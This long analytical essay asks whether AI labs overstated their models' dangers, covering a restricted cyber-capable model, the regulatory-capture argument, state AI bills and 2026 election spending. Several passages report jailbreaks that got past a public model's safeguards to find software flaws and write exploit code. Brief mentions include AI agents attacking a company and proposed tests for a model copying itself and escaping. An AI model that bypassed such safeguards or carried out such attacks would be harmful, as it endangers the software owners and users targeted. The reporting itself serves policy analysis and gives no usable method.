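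Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence two months after the announcement. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into something an attacker can use. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of that trend.

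This helps explain why some people had thought the two models were equal. Epoch found that several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored close to the maximum on some tests, which left little room to show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. The increase is consistent with a powerful new tool, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

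AISLE, a security start-up, made the stronger claim that even some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If that is right, Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic's examples made it seem. But recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than searching a large program for one, so the result depends heavily on how much help the small models had.

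The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, gave Mythos Preview a harder test. They had reportedly already used several AI tools on their code. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. We can't tell from one unusually well-checked program what the model would find elsewhere, and other partners, including Mozilla, thought much more highly of it.

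Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws might be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Anthropic had put the model's thousands of discoveries near the top of its announcement, giving most prominence to the claim with weaker independent support, which might count as exaggeration by emphasis. The claim that the model could turn flaws into attacks was more important for public safety, and it held up well.

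### What the restriction cost and earned

Outsiders have much less evidence about Altman's second point, which concerned motive. Anthropic gave up any revenue it could have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than their face value, since it had to supply only the computing power. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. In June Anthropic launched the successor at $10 and $50. If Anthropic valued the credits at the April prices, the usage they covered would have cost $40 million at the June prices.

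Anthropic may also have lost fewer sales than it seems, because it may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone. When it released a public model of the same class in June, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then planned to charge extra until it had enough capacity. This is only indirect evidence about its capacity in April, and Anthropic did not cite a shortage as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview. If capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could also have limited demand by charging more, without telling governments that the model was dangerous.

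In return, Anthropic got a lot of attention, and some of the world's largest technology companies tried its new model. It had also arranged for partners to buy access later through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. In the earlier example of a delayed release, income from restricted access made the delay uninformative. To tell whether that happened here, outsiders would need to know how much the partners later paid and how much capacity Anthropic could have offered the public. Without those figures, the restriction is only modest evidence that Anthropic was worried. The tests are much better evidence that there was reason to worry.

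### Fable 5 and the government's order

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted that Anthropic had gone from a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public version in less than three months. A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic described the model as too dangerous to release only until it was ready to sell it.

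Anthropic answered that the safeguards had changed. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity and most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of forbidden uses, and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

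So the public did not get what Anthropic had withheld in April. Commercial pressure may still have affected the release date. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if that meant blocking harmless requests, and it estimated that the classifiers would interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. If Anthropic was in a hurry, it chose to release sooner with filters that would annoy some customers rather than with looser ones.

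Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

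Anthropic obeyed but disputed the danger. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. AISLE had made a similar argument about Mythos Preview to play down Anthropic's claims, and Anthropic was now using it to defend a product it was selling.

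The two positions are compatible, because a powerful model can also do things that weaker ones can do. But Anthropic's incentives changed between April, when a dangerous model gave companies a reason to join Glasswing, and June, when a dangerous product gave the government a reason to keep it off the market. Anthropic stressed the danger in April and its limits in June, which fits the idea that a lab may overstate what its models can do and understate the chance that its safeguards will fail. Anthropic may also have been right both times. It reported that US government researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

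The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government early access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The suspension probably happened in part because officials believed Anthropic's warnings. They would have had little reason to care about a way around Fable 5's safeguards unless they thought the model behind them was dangerous, and Anthropic had been telling them so for months. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes other sources of tension. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon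 use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The administration may therefore have been more willing to act against Anthropic than against a lab it liked.

Bove also notes that Anthropic had recently filed papers for a share sale, and that investors might worry about the government's ability to switch off its models. This counts against the idea that frightening talk is simply good for business, because a lab that persuades officials its model is dangerous can't control what they do next. But how much this reveals about Anthropic's sincerity depends on what it expected in April, since a consequence it didn't foresee could not have deterred it from exaggerating.

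### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check Anthropic's claims much faster than OpenAI's. Other experts can verify a reported software flaw by examining the repair once the maintainers have fixed it. The UK institute tested Mythos Preview directly, and by June Epoch had enough results to compare it with its rivals. Other groups took up to six months to build copies of GPT-2, and most researchers waited almost nine months for the full model. Even then they could only measure how convincing its text was, because the harm OpenAI feared depended on what millions of people would write with it and how readers would react.

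Anthropic's larger warning was that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them. Tests on undefended networks can't confirm that either, and the absence of a disaster can't refute it, since the restriction may have helped to prevent one. Epoch reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which launched without a catastrophe despite scoring similarly to Mythos Preview on many tests. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, although the withheld version of Mythos Preview was stronger than GPT-5.5.

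The restriction also outlasted the publicity. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had put Fable 5.1 on general sale while limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic expanded the scheme through which security professionals apply to use its models' advanced cyber abilities, and divided it into three levels of access. Anthropic would have had little reason to keep the restriction for six months if it were purely a publicity stunt. But by then restricted access was also an established part of its business, so the restriction's persistence is weak evidence of whether worry or profit motivated it.

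A true warning can also be effective marketing. Mythos Preview's abilities attracted security teams largely because they were real. The lab's sincerity also matters less once outsiders have tested a model. Readers who distrust Anthropic can still learn from the UK institute that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network.

In September 2026, OpenAI similarly gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own rating system. Altman's objection to Anthropic's publicity may still have had some merit, but his own company had now also judged a model too dangerous to offer everyone in full.

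## The 2023 extinction statement and the call for licences

Three years before OpenAI restricted Astra, Altman asked Congress to give the government a say in which models companies could release. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry.

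When a senator at the hearing invited each witness to name two or three reforms, Altman called for a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape.

Altman thought only some developers should need a licence. He suggested requiring one for systems that used more than a certain amount of computing power or, preferably, for those with dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers. He warned that regulation could impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

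Altman was vaguer about the danger itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He didn't mention extinction, though the question gave him a good opportunity to do so if he wanted to scare senators into protecting his company.

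He also told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI. That removes the most direct financial motive, though a chief executive can gain power and standing from a company he doesn't own.

### One sentence and its signatories

Two weeks later, on 30 May, hundreds of people signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

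| Where they worked | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati (OpenAI); Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg (Google DeepMind); Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic) |
| Other technology companies | Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft); Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI); Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) |
| Universities | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto); Yoshua Bengio (Montreal); Stuart Russell and Dawn Song (Berkeley); Andrew Barto (Massachusetts); Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua) |
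| Elsewhere | Bill Gates; Ted Lieu, a US congressman; Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The one-sentence statement gave no probability or date and proposed no law. People who disagreed about what governments should do could easily sign it, so a signature is not evidence that someone wanted licences.

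### The capture argument

On the day of the statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Other critics suspected that the labs wanted something from lawmakers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Warnings of extinction make lawmakers more likely to regulate AI.
2. Regulation has fixed costs, such as lawyers, tests and paperwork, which don't shrink much for a smaller firm.
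3. Those costs therefore hurt small companies and open-source developers, who give their models away, more than they hurt the leading labs.
4. The leading labs gain more from weaker competition than they spend on compliance, so they gain from the alarm.

Suppose compliance costs every firm $10m a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $10bn in sales, and 50% for a firm with $20m, which would probably have to close.

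The large firm still has to recover its own $10m. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $50m of new sales, so at least three rivals of this size would have to close and leave it most of their customers. Driving out today's tiny competitors is barely worthwhile. The plan makes more sense if one of them would otherwise have grown large.

The argument draws on three older ideas in economics. The first comes from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Firms lobby much harder than customers because a favourable rule can gain a few firms a lot each while costing each of millions of customers only a little. Stigler expected firms to seek control over who may enter their market, among other favours, and occupational licences were one of his examples.

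Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals'. The rivals have to charge more, so the firm can raise its own price too. If it can raise the price by $2 without losing customers, it makes an extra $1 on each sale, even if no rival closes.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how moral and commercial interests can support the same regulation. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can cite the Baptists' moral objections when they pass a law that also enriches the bootleggers.

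### Who made the argument

The day after the statement, an AI researcher argued in The Conversation that licences could protect OpenAI from competitors. Those competitors could replicate most of its work from published research, and a memo purportedly leaked from Google was titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". The article quotes Mostaque, whose company released open models, describing licences as "a kinda moat". Mostaque had signed the extinction statement, so he evidently thought the danger was real and still saw that licences would protect the leading companies.

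The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the chief executives who wanted regulation as bootleggers seeking a government-protected cartel. He accepted that many of the Baptists were true believers, but suspected that others were paid to worry. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that month that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

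Ng makes the strongest accusation, that companies created fear for commercial ends. Andreessen's requires only that they took advantage of it. All three men also had something to lose from licences. Andreessen and Ng invested in start-ups, and LeCun's employer gave away its models. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of his interests should discount these criticisms for the same reason.

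### How well the steps hold up

Many of the signatories had no AI lab to protect, including pandemic and climate scientists and Hinton, who had recently left Google. Ryan Calo, the law professor who wrote the Undark essay, suspects that AI scientists have a subtler motive, because their work seems more important if the technology could end humanity. That might be true of some of the professors, but it doesn't explain why climate scientists signed.

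The fear is also much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. As Obsolete points out, Altman published his line about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. The following month he wrote that governments should regulate the development of such machines. He can't have been protecting OpenAI's market position then, but his early writing is better evidence of where the worry came from than of why he raised it in the Senate.

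Thresholds weaken the claim that regulation crushes small firms. Suppose the $10m rule applied only to models that cost at least $100m to train. The firm with $20m in revenue would pay nothing, and the rule would add at most 10% to the training cost of any model it covered. Altman told the senators that few companies could afford to train the most advanced models. If so, the cost of training already keeps small firms out, and a licence would add little to that barrier.

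Open-source developers would get less protection from a threshold. A large company such as Meta might need a licence for a powerful model that it planned to give away. If the licence required it to monitor users or withdraw the model when problems emerged, it could not comply however much it spent, because it would have no control over the copies that people had downloaded. A start-up below the threshold could then lose the free model it had built its product on. I find this the most persuasive part of the capture argument, but it depends on what a licence would require, which Altman left mostly open.

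IBM complicates the critics' argument. It earned far more than OpenAI and could easily have afforded a licence, yet Montgomery resisted a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead, so size alone doesn't make a company want licences. IBM was not competing to build the most capable chatbot, and a barrier to entering that market would have protected OpenAI and Google more than IBM.

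Altman's answer about a pause fits the capture argument better. The March moratorium letter, signed by Marcus and Musk among others, called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Altman thought this was the wrong approach and preferred audits and safety standards. He therefore favoured rules that OpenAI could probably meet over one that would have stopped it from training more powerful models. But he also said OpenAI was not training GPT-4's successor and had no plans to start within six months, so the pause might have had little effect on it.

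The senators also considered regulatory capture. When one of them asked about the risks of creating an agency, Marcus warned that it might burden small companies while achieving nothing. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal expected the companies to "run circles" around any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Lawmakers who see the problem may still write a bad law, but these senators were wary of the industry, whereas the capture argument sometimes assumes that frightened politicians will accept whatever companies offer.

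Congress created no licensing agency. Fortune (2025) reports that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". OpenAI was much larger by then, so if licences mainly protected the leading company, he had more reason to want them than before.

### Sincere believers and interested firms

At the hearing, Marcus said that Altman's fears were sincere and that this was physically apparent to someone sitting beside him. An unnamed employee of a leading lab likewise told Obsolete that the founders' concern was usually genuine and had little to do with hype or regulatory capture. Both impressions are weak evidence of what Altman believed. Even if both were right, the capture argument could still succeed, because Yandle's bootleggers can benefit from the Baptists' reasons without inventing them.

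The professors' sincerity doesn't show that the companies were sincere. Hinton could have signed because he feared extinction, while an executive might have signed because he expected a rule that would hurt his competitors. One person can also have both motives and may not know which is stronger. Even if licences would enrich OpenAI, Hinton could still be right about the danger, and licences could still be a good idea.

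Outsiders can therefore learn little about a lab's beliefs from its request for licences. Altman's proposal to exempt small companies is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, since a lab interested only in blocking start-ups would not want the exemption. But he gave up nothing by proposing it, and a lab that mainly feared competition from Google or Meta might propose it too.

### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

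Calo objected mainly to the attention the statement gave to extinction. He accepted that most signatories were sincere, but argued that money and attention are finite, and that the signatories acknowledged this by calling extinction a "priority". He expected action on extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer scientists.

The editors of *Nature* took a similar view in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes them as saying that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". This conflicts with the capture argument, which holds that such talk brings regulation and that the labs profit from that regulation. A company could want both strict licences for future models and light rules for the products it already sells. Calo notes that Altman, while warning of extinction, also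 threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome.

Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thinks the editors reasoned badly about danger. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention, so dismissing the risk of extinction requires a very strong case. He also thinks people assessing a risk should ignore attacks on the motives of those who raise it, unless the motives affect their credibility. That exception applies much more to a lab's chief executive than to a retired professor. Even if Price is right that the risk deserves attention, talking about it could still crowd out other problems.

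At the Senate hearing, the senators asked about elections, jobs, privacy, children and local news, so talk of long-term risks didn't crowd out current ones there. Near the end, Marcus observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman called the focus on current risks appropriate, but wanted time for the later ones as well.

Hoes and Gilardi found that apocalyptic warnings leave the public just as alert to present threats. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in content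 but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms started higher, and in the first experiment the extinction headlines raised those slightly too.

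The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses produces some striking results by luck, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If a few headlines distract people at all, the effect is probably small.

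But these participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas legislatures have limited time for hearings and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of warnings from famous executives.

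According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. However, the committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

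## What the labs lobbied for when laws were written, 2023 to 2026

If labs warned of extinction to win protective regulation, they should have supported binding rules once lawmakers began to write them. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York wrote such rules, and the labs' letters show what the labs wanted.

A lab might oppose one bill while hoping for a law that would hurt its rivals more, so opposition to a single bill is inconclusive. To interpret a lab's position, we need to know what each law would have cost a large lab and which companies it exempted.

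### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. While drafting it, officials considered treating general-purpose models, which customers adapt to many tasks, as high-risk regardless of how they were used. In June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony, Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the law. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes a seven-page paper in which OpenAI told EU officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system".

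OpenAI had sent the paper in September 2022, eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, so a change of view could explain what looked like hypocrisy in the story. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the draft had since changed substantially. Altman's threat to leave Europe is harder to explain as a change of view, because he made it in the same month as his Senate testimony.

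OpenAI, like Microsoft and Google, wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use models for high-risk purposes. That would have moved costs from a few large developers to their customers, many of them smaller. This position was self-interested, but it doesn't fit the capture argument, under which large labs would welcome heavy duties rather than pass them on.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted in the text that EU legislators approved that June. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* notes that the text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, the text placed more limited requirements on the makers of "foundation models", a category that OpenAI had encouraged.

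### What SB 1047 required

California came closer to what Altman had asked the Senate for. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to:

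- write a safety plan before training, publish a redacted version, and be able to shut the model down
- test the model before release, and withhold it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- let staff report dangers to the state without retaliation.

A large lab could easily have afforded the paperwork. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already adopted similar plans voluntarily, and the bill would have made such plans enforceable. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300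 million for a later one, on top of any damages.

The bill placed no duties on a start-up that trained a cheaper model, or on one that adapted a covered model using $10 million or less of computing power. For companies that gave their models away, the shutdown requirement covered only the copies they still controlled. But they also had to take reasonable care that copies altered by other people would not pose an unreasonable risk, and that requirement could have protected labs that keep their models closed.

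### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI kept its models closed but still opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI's one objection to the bill's safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear threats was that state agencies would enforce them.

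The federal bills OpenAI preferred would have placed little burden on it. As OpenAI described them, one gave Congress's backing to a federal AI safety institute, another widened access to research resources, and a third supported AI education. OpenAI may sincerely have wanted a single national law, but Congress was not close to passing one that would bind the labs the way SB 1047 would have.

The letter also described AI much less alarmingly than the statement Altman had signed 15 months earlier. It supported the bill's aim of safe development and acknowledged possible national security risks, but it compared the arrival of AI to the creation of the telephone or the internet, while the statement had compared AI's risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war. This is some evidence for the deflation claim, since OpenAI gave the milder description when a law was at stake. But it doesn't prove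 that OpenAI was hiding its views, because a company officer writing about one state bill had less reason to discuss extinction than the statement's signatories did.

Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill.

### Anthropic's two letters

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic opposed SB 1047. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says the company publicly opposed it. The letters show that this was true in July 2024 but not by late August.

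On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised to support the bill if lawmakers adopted all its proposed amendments, and said it might or might not do so if they adopted only some, as they later did.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Scrap a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division | Scrapped it, but created a Board of Frontier Models with narrower powers |
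| Largely end enforcement before harm occurs | Limited the largest fines to actual harm or imminent threats, but let the state seek court orders earlier |
| Count the quality of a lab's safety plan when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
| Drop checks by cloud companies on large customers | Kept them |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower protections | Kept them |

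On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this", and it never asked him to sign. Anthropic said the burden was feasible for companies like itself and warned of serious misuse of AI in perhaps one to three years. It also doubted that Congress would act in time, which undercut OpenAI's case for waiting.

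Anthropic's amendments would mostly have made the law easier on Anthropic. The main one replaced state enforcement before a disaster with liability after one. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. That is a reasonable worry, but liability deters a company less when the damage could exceed its assets, and not at all when nobody survives to sue. Liability therefore works worst for the disasters that Anthropic's leaders most feared. In its July letter making this case, Anthropic described catastrophes as "still hypothetical", although it also said models would very probably become capable of such harm in the near future.

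Anthropic was still willing to accept more liability than it already had, which it would not have offered if it cared only about avoiding costs. Its August letter is modest evidence of sincerity. Anthropic could have joined OpenAI in opposing the bill if it had wanted to kill it, though it did not ask for the bill to be signed.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was to the exemption that protected small companies. Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not adopt OpenAI's argument, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act.

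### The transparency laws

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis of a draft called its approach "light-touch." The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each model, but sets no standards for the plan. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The state legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to reduce them.

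| Law | Which developers it covers | Largest fine | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Those training models with over $100 million of computing power | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | Opposed | Opposed the July version, mildly favoured the amended one |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU standards instead | Endorsed |
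| RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | Supported on signing, while asking for a federal law | The same |

Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53. The law resembles the plan in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, including the 15-day deadline for most incident reports, but omits the added liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies declare "very weak" practices and risk only public disapproval. A year later it endorsed a law with roughly that weakness, perhaps because the veto had shown that nothing stronger would pass.

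Two other California bills from 2025 relied on private auditors. SB 813, as introduced, offered developers some legal protection if an approved private body certified their models. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. Neither would have burdened a large lab much, because certification was voluntary and the registration rule applied only to auditors. A lab that didn't fear catastrophe could still want SB 813 for the legal protection, so its support would be little evidence of what it believed about the risk.

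### David Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark of Anthropic described his fear of AI. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about SB 53, because few start-ups earn $500 million a year and a company that does can easily pay a $1 million fine.

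Sacks had a stronger argument about the number of laws. If fifty states each wrote their own, a company approaching the threshold would need lawyers who understood all of them, which Anthropic could more easily afford. Separate state laws would impose that cost whatever Anthropic's motives were. Sacks had his own interests too, as a venture capitalist serving an administration that wanted lighter rules.

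### Money in the 2026 midterms

By the midterms, people at the labs were funding both sides of the dispute. Leading the Future, a network of political committees founded in August 2025, supported candidates who wanted one national approach to AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend up to $125 million. By June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), it had $25 million in support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Meta announced $65 million for its own committees in state races.

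On the other side, Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. Amodei personally gave $1 million to an allied political committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

Anthropic says the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections, though some newspapers described the money as funding for candidates. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

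Reports also overstate Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funding. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says Anthropic gave half of the group's $80 million. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that total in June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. If Anthropic's July gift was in addition to the $80 million, its share was at most 40%.

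The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost his primary in June. OpenAI had welcomed the final version of the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against Bores. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, although its global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the network. After OpenAI staff protested, Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million.

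| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected, by early November | 10 | 41 |

The success rates are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

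Both networks appealed to voters on subjects other than superhuman AI. Leading the Future planned advertisements about economic opportunity and immigration. Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that Public First's early campaigns praised one senator's work on children's online safety and another's support for limits on chip exports. Even Public First, which had the most reason to warn voters about extinction, apparently thought other subjects would win more votes.

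### National rules and the White House accord

In 2026 the labs' public positions moved closer together. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests by outside auditors and for government power to block the release of systems that failed safety standards. When Anthropic announced its July donation, it argued that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

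OpenAI's call was consistent with its 2024 letter asking for federal regulation. It also came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, when some regulation probably looked more likely whatever OpenAI wanted. A national law could be stricter than SB 53, or it could replace state laws with something weaker. We can't tell which from the word "mandatory", since a mandatory law could still require very little.

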